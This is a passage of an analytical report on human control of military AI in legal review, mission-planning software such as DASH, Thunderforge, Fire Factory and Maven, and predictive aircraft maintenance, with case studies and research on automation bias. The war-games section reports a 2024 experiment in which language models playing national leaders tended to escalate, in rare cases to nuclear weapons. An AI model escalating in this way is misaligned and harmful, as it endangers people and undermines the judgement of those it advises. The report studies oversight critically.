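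Even the broader reading covers little logistics software. A program that forecasts demand for tyres helps an army keep its own trucks running and does nothing directly to the enemy. If supporting the fighting were enough to require an Article 36 review, boots and food would need one too. Planning software is harder to classify, because a draft plan may include both supply routes and targets. The 2019 guiding principles do not resolve the dispute, since the principle on legal review repeats the treaty's wording. Liivoja notes that the principles use half a dozen terms for what they cover.

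Legal review is meant to find out whether a system is unlawful before anyone relies on it, and that purpose applies well beyond weapons. Reviewers would have to consult different law, however. For a recruitment test that might be the law on discrimination and personal data, and for a maintenance program the rules on airworthiness. A review under the law of armed conflict would cover almost none of this. Britain's directive on military AI sets out something close to a broader review, though an ethical one. It instructs project teams to identify everyone a system affects and assess what it could do to each group. Liivoja thinks this goes much further than existing law, because it includes subtle effects such as the loss of skills.

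Any such review also has to deal with software that changes. A lawyer can examine a new artillery shell once and rely on the result for years, but engineers may retrain a forecasting program every month. It would be sensible to repeat the review when the program's purpose or its effects on people change, and to leave routine updates to testers.

### Trained users

Soldiers need to know their weapons' effects and limits well enough to spare civilians. The law does not demand much technical knowledge of them. Liivoja gives the example that a combatant need not understand the physics of projectiles or wounds. The equivalent for a supply planner is knowing what the planning program leaves out and when it tends to fail.

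This reason for training holds even where there is no attack, because an untrained person can do little in a corrective or resilience role. But governments may also favor training for bad reasons, since it is often cheaper than redesigning a system and makes it easier to blame users. Training may not remove problems such as automation bias.

American railway rules combine the two approaches. Crootof and colleagues report that designers of certain train control systems must allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, warn her well before she has to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. That last duty would suit military software well. For example, a supplier might assume that planners will read every warning, and someone could test this by watching planners work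 for a week.

Crootof and colleagues caution that such detailed rules come from fields where failures kill people, and that the effort they require may be harder to justify elsewhere. Aircraft maintenance probably warrants them because failures there can also kill people, but a page of instructions is enough for a program that orders stationery.

### How the principles change

| Weapons principle | Reason for it | Does the reason hold without an attack? | Form outside weapons |
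|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement on each decision | The law of attack; the dignity of the person attacked; catching errors | Partly | Individual decisions where one error could cost a life or damage a person's prospects; limits on the program elsewhere |
| Responsibility within a chain of command | Machines cannot answer for harm | Yes | Named people answer for design, purchase, data and use, with power over their part |
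| Limits on time, place and task | Long or wide use brings unforeseen situations | Yes, mostly for task | Defined uses; expiry dates; limits on place where conditions matter |
| Foreseeable behaviour | Attackers must anticipate a weapon's effects | Yes, in a changed form | Known error rates and consequences |
| Power to stop the system | Attackers must be able to call off an unlawful attack | Yes | An off switch, a practised fallback and a way to undo results |
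| Legal review | A new weapon may be unlawful | Yes, but Article 36 usually does not apply | Review under the law that governs the task |
| Trained users | Users must know a weapon's effects and limits | Yes | Training in the program's failures; design that suits its users |

The view that human control belongs only to the use of force is strongest for the principle of individual judgement, because two of the three reasons for that principle depend on there being an attack. The reasons for most of the other principles apply even when there is no attack.

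The seven weapons principles also omit any requirement to explain a decision to the person it affects. The general texts on military AI say that systems should be understandable and auditable, but they focus mainly on the people who build and use those systems. Nobody gives a target reasons before an attack, so the justificatory role has had little place in the weapons debate. A soldier whom software passes over for promotion can reasonably ask why, but rules copied from the weapons principles would give her no right to an answer.

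## Mission planning: where the decision to use force begins

Mission planning, unlike parts forecasting, often determines who is attacked. Anyone who would require human control only for selecting and attacking targets therefore has to say when selection begins in a planning process that can take weeks.

### From a task to an order

A headquarters receives a task, analyses it and develops several courses of action. It compares them, the commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders. Armed forces divide this process into different numbers of steps. The US Air Force uses 13 for its planning software, and drafting courses of action is only one of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

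The Pentagon wanted Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning system, to help with nearly the whole planning sequence. Besides drafting plans and testing them in simulations, the software was meant to summarise large volumes of information, find patterns in it, write orders and compare the advantages and risks of each course of action, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). The table matches these functions to the planning steps.

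| Step | What people settle | What software can do | Effect on the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The aim, the limits, the losses they will accept | Summarise orders from above | May drop a limit from the summary |
| Analysis | Facts and assumptions about the enemy, the ground and civilians | Flag what looks important | Discards what it does not flag |
| Courses of action | Which ways of reaching the aim deserve work | Draft plans | Generates options |
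| Comparison | How much speed, losses and civilian harm each count | Simulate and score the plans | Ranks options and may discard low scorers |
| Choice | Which plan to carry out | Present a shortlist | None, if the commander can see beyond the shortlist |
| Orders | Who does what, and when | Draft and send orders | Generates details the commander may not have considered |

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental program for drafting courses of action, and lists faster planning and less work for staff among the benefits of such tools. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a proposal to go further and have AI agents issue the orders once a commander has chosen a course of action, which might save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. Some of those hours are probably wasted, but in others a captain reads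 the draft and catches errors, such as a route over a bridge that cannot bear a tank.

A staff can use the same software to plan a strike or to plan operations that involve no attack, such as evacuating an embassy or moving a brigade by rail. Planning a strike in advance necessarily includes choosing the target. Most combat plans fall between these cases. They set a place, a time and a kind of weapon, and leave the choice of particular targets to whoever is there on the day.

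### A free choice among the plans that are left

Suppose a brigade has to stop ammunition from reaching the enemy across a river. Software drafts 300 plans and scores each on how soon it would work and how much it would endanger the brigade. The ten best plans all involve bombing a bridge in the middle of a town, and differ only in the hour, the aircraft and the bomb. Plan 41 would block a railway yard outside the town, but would take effect 36 hours later. The commander sees only the top ten, questions her staff closely about them and orders one. Nobody hurried her and she could have refused them all, but nobody in the headquarters decided to bomb the town rather than wait 36 hours. That choice resulted from scoring the plans on speed and danger to the brigade, but not on danger to the townspeople.

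Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers who can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Her legal adviser cannot apply this rule to plan 41 if he never sees it. He might still accept the bridge if he did, because an effect that comes 36 hours later may not be a similar advantage. Plan 41 also matters for policy, because whether the force should strike often depends on what else it could do. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a policy adviser considers whether the force should strike, while a legal adviser considers whether it lawfully could.

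Commanders have always chosen from a shortlist. A human staff may develop three plans and reject a dozen others without recording them. Software could improve on this by saving every rejected plan with its score. The main difference between staff and software is whether the commander can find out why an option was rejected. She can ask a staff officer why he rejected a plan and tell him he was wrong. A score of 61 against 78 is harder to challenge unless the software also shows what went into it.

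### The DASH experiments

The best public data on machine-made plans come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH 2, developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets already identified. People working without the tools produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the ten would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and catching them takes more expertise than catching an obvious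 blunder.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made many mistakes. Henley added that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. If 70 percent of 300 options are valid, 90 are not. No staff could check all 300 before a decision, so a person, or more likely a program, has to discard most of them first.

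In DASH 3, in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team tested tools alongside American, British and Canadian personnel on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled naval vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and the software less than a minute. 48 percent of the people's options were "viable and tactically valid", against 97 percent for the best tool.

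The Air Force judged the plans, as Breaking Defense reported, and was also running the program that would use the tools. The scores may still be right, but neither account explains how the graders defined "viable" or whether they knew which plans came from software. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. A fairer comparison would include the best human team or the average tool.

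Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, also cautioned that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants and the software were given about 20 pages of background. Unlike the software, people forgot parts of it under pressure, but the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narratives so that its program could read them. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

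Another reason for caution is that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced events such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 involved weather, so the later test was weak in one of the areas where the software was known to fail.

The most important gap for human control is that the published results do not show how often people caught the software's bad plans. One participant said that her trust in the tools grew as she used them, and that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". Whether her trust was justified depends on whether she could find the other 20 percent. A plan can also be "viable" without being wise, so all ten plans for bombing the bridge could have passed even if bombing it was a mistake.

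The Air Force held another DASH event in 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers measured the operators' workload and tested a faster way to buy software, but gives no figures on the quality of the plans.

### Thunderforge in the Pacific

Thunderforge is meant for use in real headquarters. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), the US Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which the staff faces a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said his staff was already using a language model to assess courses of action.

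The system can also criticise plans. An IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes several AI agents that examine a plan from different military angles and point out weaknesses the planners missed. Such an agent might have flagged that nobody had considered the railway yard. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said the approach should move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they apply strategic judgment to the options the system generates. They would then be judging plans after the software had determined the options, the stage at which the brigade commander went wrong.

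Bryce Goodman, who leads the program, acknowledged that a language model can produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. Staff could catch that error with a map. An equally convincing plan could rely on a port too shallow for the ship, and staff would have to know the port to notice. None of these accounts reports how many of Thunderforge's drafts were usable.

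### Language models in war games

In an early experiment in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of simulated countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the result is mostly of historical interest. It is still a good reason to test new models before relying on their advice.

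Most recent military experiments instead test whether the models help a staff. In November 2025, a US staff college ran an AI-supported exercise in which two groups of 16 officers developed courses of action over three days and then tested them in a war game, according to Small Wars Journal. The scenario was a campaign in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy that kept ships out of the area and threatened supplies. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the first AI-enabled war game held by NATO's training centre in Stavanger, on 28 November. The centre used language models for all parts of the game at once to see whether people and models could work together.

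Another experiment, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, comes closer to what a commander would need. The staff doubted a result and reran the turn with different assumptions. Friendly combat power fell to 65 percent with only marginally effective artillery, to 70 percent with only marginally effective air support, and to 55 percent with both. The exercise exposed an assumption that the staff had not realised it was making. The reruns show that the AI's output responded sensibly to the inputs, but a real battle might still go differently, so the article goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's logic was sound. Still, the method takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the software.

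Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory are building classified versions of two such tools and regard war games as a low-risk use of language models, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). The risk is low when officers play to learn. But if a staff uses the results to rank plans for a real operation, an error in the war game can lead it to reject the better plan.

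### Fire Factory

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Israeli military was using a program called Fire Factory to organise air raids. Once the military has approved targets, the program calculates munition loads, assigns the targets to aircraft and drones in order of priority, and proposes a schedule. A separate system recommends the targets. An Israeli official said that people vet each target and each raid plan. A colonel said that work that used to take hours now took minutes, plus a few more minutes for human review.

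Fire Factory's output determines when a building is hit and with which weapon, although on a narrow definition of the use of force it is planning and supply software, because it does not choose targets. The timing matters because an office block that is full in the afternoon may be empty at three in the morning. The choice of weapon matters too. Suppose, hypothetically, that a depot runs short of small bombs and the program assigns a 900-kilogram bomb to a target for which a 110-kilogram one would have been enough. The shortage would then have raised the expected number of civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported no such error. The law of attack requires care in choosing weapons as well as targets, so human control has to include more than approving the target beforehand. In this example, the reviewer would have to notice the larger bomb in those few minutes.

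The report relied heavily on the military's own description, and Israel does not appear to have published how often reviewers change the schedules. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a real check.

American planners want to connect the same things. Stephenson explained in March 2026 that to send a ship to launch a missile, a staff has to know whether the ship has the fuel to get there, how it will reload, and what state the launcher is in. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reported that his command is trying to have AI agents handle these questions together. Stephenson also said that his commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, insists on "human agency" for offensive weapons. But a fuel estimate could rule out a ship and its missiles before anybody decides whether to launch.

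### What is known about the Iran war

In its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir, to help choose targets and weapons. Senior officials have openly said so, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works, based on public demonstrations and Palantir's documentation. A user selects a target that the software has detected, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user then orders the strike from the same screen.

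Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls the middle part of this "a course of action". He means the direction of attack and the munitions for one strike, whereas a military staff normally uses the term for a plan that may involve thousands of people. The best-documented AI planning in the war was therefore closely tied to individual strikes. Palantir also lists "deliberate planning" among Maven's functions, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes unnamed Washington Post sources who claim that the system turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". That claim may be true, but no official finding supports it.

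CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the average is a poor guide to how long people had to think about each target, because several teams may have worked in parallel and staffs may have prepared many of the targets months before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. His assurance does not cover how long they had or what they could see. In an earlier exercise, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff, which suggests how few people may be involved. Most of the 2,000 were presumably moving data between systems, but the larger staff also had more people who could notice an outdated map.

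An outdated map or something similar seems to have contributed to the war's worst known targeting error. On the first day, a US missile apparently struck a primary school in Minab that stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its compound. UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts differ somewhat. US investigators said early on that American forces were probably responsible.

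AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released the investigators' report and said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The claim about AI is therefore an account of an unpublished finding, and it deserves more weight than speculation but less than the finding itself. It is also unclear what form the over-reliance took. Software may have put the school on a target list, or officers may have skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it.

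Even if AI had no part in it, the Minab strike shows how little the final approval can achieve. If everyone was working from imagery that predated the school, the officer who approved the strike had no way to see the mistake, and someone had to catch it during analysis. Staffs made such errors long before they had AI, so the case supports better checks early in planning more clearly than any rule about AI.

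A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 added arguments but almost no new facts about the war. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the Pentagon was even checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because the department's inspector general found in May that its program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Annual reports on civilian casualties do not have to state whether AI contributed, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed requiring this.

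### What people would need in order to control a plan

On the agency view, people have to be able to foresee, decide and change what happens. For a plan, this requires four fairly concrete things.

People should set the aims and assumptions before the software runs. In the bridge example, an officer would have written down how long the brigade could wait and specified that harm to the townspeople counts against a plan. Each important assumption, such as "the school building is a barracks", needs a date and a person responsible for it.

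The commander also has to see what the software rejected. She can't read 290 plans, but the software could group them by kind and show her the best plan in each group, with the reason it scored lower. This summary could be short, since one line about the railway yard would have been enough.

If none of the plans is good, the staff needs time to build another. The people in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to draft courses of action for small problems. A headquarters that allows five minutes between the software's output and the decision has ruled out a human alternative, even if its rules provide for one.

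Finally, the commander needs the power to send the plan back. Commanders formally have that power, but it is of little use if the next headquarters up has already issued a timetable based on the software's estimate. Her planners need some of that power too, since they are more likely than she is to know that a figure is wrong.

### What would settle the dispute

People who want human control only over the use of force can point out that much planning involves no attack, and that software may do some of it better than tired officers. DASH 3 gives them modest support. Requiring people to draft every plan by hand could get soldiers killed. But supporters of this view would have to treat any planning that fixes the target, weapon, place or time of an attack as part of the use of force, or their rule would not cover Fire Factory. Their position is defensible with that addition, though it leaves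 little combat planning outside the rule.

The agency view better explains the case of the brigade commander, who approves freely but does not make the decision that matters most. However, no published trial shows that commanders who see rejected options make better choices, and in a fast-moving battle the extra minutes could lead to deaths.

The view that human involvement should rise with possible harm suits the variety of plans, since an evacuation by rail and an air raid would be treated differently. But when a task arrives, the options do not exist yet, so nobody knows how dangerous the eventual plan will be. Officials would have to classify the task by the worst plan it could reasonably produce, which would put nearly every combat task in the strictest class.

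An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give several staffs the same software and the same set of problems, some of which contain a false assumption, such as that an inhabited district is empty. Some staffs would see only a shortlist, while others would see the best plan of each kind and the reasons for any rejections. Graders from outside the program, not told which staff had produced which plan, would record how often each group caught the false assumption and how long it took. The case for showing rejected options would be much weaker if the second group did no better. If it did much better, a rule that applies only once somebody picks a target would be hard to defend.

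## Predictive maintenance: whether human checks catch wrong predictions

The person who clears a helicopter to fly can't see inside its gearbox the way a commander can read a plan before approving it, so he relies on sensors, records and sometimes software that estimates which parts will fail. A wrong estimate can kill the crew even when no one has used force. Aviation also has stricter ordinary rules than most military work, because named people must sign for an aircraft before it flies. Aviation maintenance is therefore a good test of the view that ordinary management is enough to control military AI outside the use of force.

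### From a sensor reading to a signature

For a helicopter gearbox, predictive maintenance might work like this:

1. Sensors record vibration, temperature and metal particles in the oil, and ground staff download the recordings after the flight.
2. Engineers match the recordings to repair histories, which show how long each gearbox had flown, when mechanics removed it and what they found.
3. A model compares recordings from gearboxes that soon failed with recordings from gearboxes that kept working. It then estimates each gearbox's chance of failing in, say, the next 50 flying hours.
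4. The software issues an alert if the estimate is above a threshold that engineers have chosen.
5. A maintenance controller turns the alert into a work order to inspect or replace the gearbox, or decides to wait.
6. Mechanics do the work and sign for it. An authorised person then checks the aircraft's records and releases it to fly.

The third step doesn't have to involve AI. Engineers can set a fixed limit on vibration instead, and according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), predictive maintenance does not always require machine learning. When it does, accurate repair histories matter a great deal because the model learns from them. A mechanic who replaces a healthy gearbox as a precaution and records it as failed gives the model a false example.

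A wrong prediction can lead to a needless repair or a missed failure. A needless repair uses up a spare part and mechanics' time, and reassembling a gearbox can introduce a new fault. US Air Force depots have little time to spare. In fiscal 2024, 73 percent of the aircraft in them were behind their original target date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. A missed failure may do no harm if a pump stops on the ground, but a gearbox failure can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard.

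### A thousand gearboxes

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes, and ten of them will fail before their next inspection. The model catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 sound ones.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 49 | about 58 |
| No alert | 1 | about 941 | about 942 |

Only nine of the 58 alerts, or 15 percent, concern a gearbox that will fail, although the supplier could truthfully say that the model is right about 95 percent of the time. Failures are so rare that even a small error rate among sound gearboxes produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

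A mechanic who only reviews the software's alerts can prevent many needless repairs, but she cannot reduce the number of missed failures. Even if she inspects all 58 flagged gearboxes, she will not find the tenth failing one, because the software did not flag it. She may also miss more failures by dismissing real alerts. If she correctly dismisses 40 of the false alerts but also dismisses one of the real ones, needless repairs fall from 49 to nine, but missed failures rise from one to two.

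Engineers can reduce the number of missed failures by lowering the alert threshold. The model might then catch all ten failures but wrongly flag 15 percent of the sound gearboxes. That would produce about 158 alerts, of which 6 percent would be real. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless inspections to accept for the crew's safety, and this decision probably matters more than any single review of an alert.

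A high share of valid alerts does not mean that a model catches most failures. GAO cites an airline that claims more than 95 percent of its predictive alerts are valid. To match that while catching nine failures, the model in the example could wrongly flag fewer than one of its 990 sound gearboxes. The airline may have a much better model, or parts that fail more often. It may also have set its alert threshold so high that it misses more failures. Readers cannot tell which from the 95 percent figure, because it leaves out every part that never triggered an alert.

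Spot checks on unflagged gearboxes rarely catch a particular failure. Opening a random tenth of the 942, about 94 gearboxes, gives a one-in-ten chance of finding the faulty one. Over several years, such checks would help the fleet's engineers estimate how many faults the model misses. Keeping some fixed inspections of every gearbox, or adding a second sensor that detects faults in a different way, would better protect the next crew.

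### What the US armed forces have measured

The Pentagon first issued a policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the armed services were running trials but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Some Army officials still considered the method somewhat experimental. GAO attributed the slow adoption to weak oversight, vague objectives and little support among ordinary maintainers, according to Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022).

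The services did report successes. Sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said finding it may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that early replacement of faulty parts on helicopters such as the H-1 had prevented 29 emergency landings. The Navy also reported that, after it introduced a predictive tool for its F/A-18 jets in 2019, episodes in which problems such as lack of oxygen impaired pilots fell by about 80 percent.

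These results are encouraging, especially the Apache case, where mechanics might otherwise have found the fault too late. But the services supplied the examples, which were all successes, so they don't show how many failures the software missed. GAO found that the services generally had no measures of how well predictive maintenance worked, although the Navy had developed some. There was even less information on how people responded to the predictions. By June 2022, only one Navy ship, the destroyer *Mason*, had tested how its crew reacted to predictive prompts.

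GAO made 16 recommendations and, as of January 2026, counted nine as implemented and seven as open. Each service now has an office or group responsible for predictive maintenance, and all but the Marine Corps have a plan for expanding it. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps to set measurable goals and monitor results. The Army expected to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force had promised its measures by December 2025 but had not sent GAO an update.

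Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs to know how often the system has been wrong. Three of the four services have not shown that they collect that information systematically, which is a problem for human control. Suppliers are building AI-based predictive maintenance into the support they sell, according to Shephard Media's *How AI is reshaping defence procurement through sustainment* (2026). An armed force that buys such support without asking for a record of missed failures may find it hard to get one later.

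### Overriding the F-35's records

Staff who work with unreliable alerts may learn to ignore them. The F-35 fighter jet depended on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which handled its maintenance records, spare parts and mission planning. Certain parts had electronic records that included how much longer the part could be used. F-35 policy allowed an aircraft to fly only if ALIS held a record for each of these parts.

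GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) reported that electronic records for parts were often wrong, corrupt or missing. Staff at all five bases GAO visited said ALIS then signalled that aircraft should be grounded, often when mechanics knew the parts were safe and correctly fitted. One base had up to 400 record problems a week. Its staff said squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty or missing records, each of which should have grounded it. GAO also cites an inspector general's finding that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018 arrived without an electronic record.

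Squadron leaders had the power to overrule the system, and in many cases they were probably right to do so. However, staff at the bases warned that people who constantly ignored false alerts could ignore a genuine one. Mechanics had started keeping their own spreadsheets because they didn't trust ALIS. This took an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year at one base, and staff at another worried that they might miss something critical when tracking by hand. One commander normally had data problems fixed before a flight but said that in wartime his squadron would fly anyway and accept the risk.

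The signals GAO described came from a rule that grounded an aircraft when a record was missing, not from AI predictions. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues, adopts a definition under which an AI system can learn from data and improve its own behaviour, and a check for a missing file does neither. A machine-learning model could cause the same trouble if most of its alerts were false. If only 15 percent were correct, a mechanic would have good reason to doubt any single alert but would still be wrong to dismiss them all.

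The Pentagon has since been replacing ALIS with an upgraded system called ODIN. GAO has closed both of its recommendations. The first was for a redesign strategy, which the department published in November 2021. The second was to measure how the software affects the fleet, and in April 2026 the department showed that it was doing so. GAO mentions measures such as how quickly users can complete maintenance tasks and what share of aircraft can fly their missions. Two other measures would also be useful: the share of grounding signals that turn out to be false, and how often a squadron leader overrides a correct one.

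### The Osprey off Yakushima

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force CV-22B Osprey crashed near the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. A gear had broken apart in the left proprotor gearbox, which carries power from the engine to the rotor.

The gearbox had chip detectors, which use magnets to catch metal particles in the oil. An electric current burns off small particles, and the cockpit display then shows a "chip burn" message. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence below, with approximate times.

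| Minutes after first message | Message | Landing rule | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two chip burns, 23 seconds apart | None yet | Continued the exercise |
| 12 | Third chip burn | Land as soon as practical | Continued, with an air base about 10 miles behind |
| 17 | Fourth chip burn | Same | The flight engineer left his seat to help fix an intelligence receiver |
| 27 | Fifth chip burn | Same | Continued |
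| 30 | Chips that would not burn off | Land as soon as possible | Turned towards Yakushima, about 60 miles away |
| Shortly before landing | Chip detector failure | Previous rule still applied | Waited for another aircraft to take off |
| 49 | Gearbox failure | | Lost control half a mile from the runway |

"As soon as practical" means that a long flight is inadvisable but lets the pilot decide when and where to land. The pilot turned down his co-pilot's suggestion to check the distance to the nearest airfield with an onboard mapping tool. When the display later indicated a failed detector, the pilot said he was no longer worried, because he assumed the earlier warnings had been errors. The flight engineer reminded him that the chip warning was still showing. According to ABC News' *Japan Osprey crash caused by cracks in a gear*, investigators found that the co-pilot had not been direct about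 his unease.

None of the warnings came from AI. The detectors found real metal, and the crew had the authority to land and 49 minutes to do so. In the gearbox example, this would count as one of the nine failures that the system catches, but human review turned it into a miss. The board's president found that the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions both caused the crash.

The crew also had poor information. A chip burn message appeared as white text without a sound, and disappeared once someone acknowledged it. A separate system recorded vibration and temperature in the gearboxes, but the crew could not see its data in flight because ground staff downloaded it after landing. The board listed failure to provide adequate information and problems with the warning system among the human factors. Katz (2024) reported in *Accident Investigation Board Report On Osprey Crash in Japan* that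 the office that manages the Osprey had not effectively passed relevant data to the armed services. A pilot who knew more about what repeated chip burns could mean might have turned back after the third.

Better software might not have predicted the failure either. Defense One (2024) reported that this type of gear had never failed before, according to the board's president, and that the Air Force still did not know the cause in August 2024. A model trained on past failures would have had no example of this one. It might have detected unusual vibration, but nobody could have known from experience whether such a signal was a reason to land.

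### When people follow a machine and when they ignore it

The F-35 squadrons and the Osprey crew trusted warnings too little, but research on automation bias is mostly about people who trust machines too much. Psychologists distinguish between following a wrong prompt, which in maintenance can lead to a needless repair, and failing to notice a problem because no prompt appeared, which can lead to a missed failure.

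In a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving the advice. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make mechanics trust AI more without improving their judgement, though the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences.

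A small 2025 trial with professionals supports the same conclusion. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 7 to 21. The doctors' training did not prevent this gap, although the trial did not include untrained doctors for comparison.

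In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and having to do this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A maintenance office could easily create the same problem by asking for a written justification from mechanics who dismiss an alert but not from those who follow it.

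None of these experiments involved mechanics, and all of them gave people advice to assess, so they provide little evidence about whether a mechanic would notice a failing gearbox that triggers no alert. The error rate of the advice may also have been very different from that of a particular maintenance program. People who see mostly false alerts probably learn to dismiss them, as at the F-35 bases, while people who see almost no false alerts may stop looking for faults the software has not flagged. If so, making alerts more reliable would lead people to dismiss fewer of them but could also make people less likely to look for unflagged faults.

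### What the signature covers

Airworthiness rules already provide much of what supporters of human control want. US Air Force staff record an aircraft's condition, faults and repairs on a set of forms. Mechanics sign for their work, and an authorised person reviews the open faults and signs a release before a flight. Certain faults ground the aircraft until someone qualified clears them. These rules identify who is responsible and give that person power to stop the flight, which is more than many proposals for military AI do. People who would require human control only for the use of force can reasonably say that aviation developed these rules without relying on a principle from weapons policy.

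However, the release covers only known faults. If the software has passed a failing gearbox as healthy, the form lists no open fault, and the person who signs it can follow every rule and still release an unsafe aircraft. If investigators later hold the last signatory responsible, they will be blaming someone who had no way to find the fault.

The more important decision may come months earlier, when engineers use predictions to change the inspection schedule. GAO reports that the Navy adjusted maintenance intervals for H-1 parts, including main rotor gearboxes, and estimated that this avoided $100 million in costs over five years. The change may have been safe, but when mechanics open a gearbox less often, the crew depends more on the model to detect faults between inspections. Airworthiness rules normally require an engineering authority to approve such changes. That approval is a much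 weaker safeguard if the engineers don't know how many failures the model misses, or if the supplier later retrains the model without telling them.

The rules also assume that the records are good and that knowledge reaches the people who need it. At the F-35 bases, faulty records made overrides routine when they should be exceptional. In the Osprey case, relevant data stayed with the program office. Requiring a signature doesn't solve either problem, and if commanders respond by adding a second signature, two people will probably rely on the same incomplete form.

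### What people would need to know and be able to change

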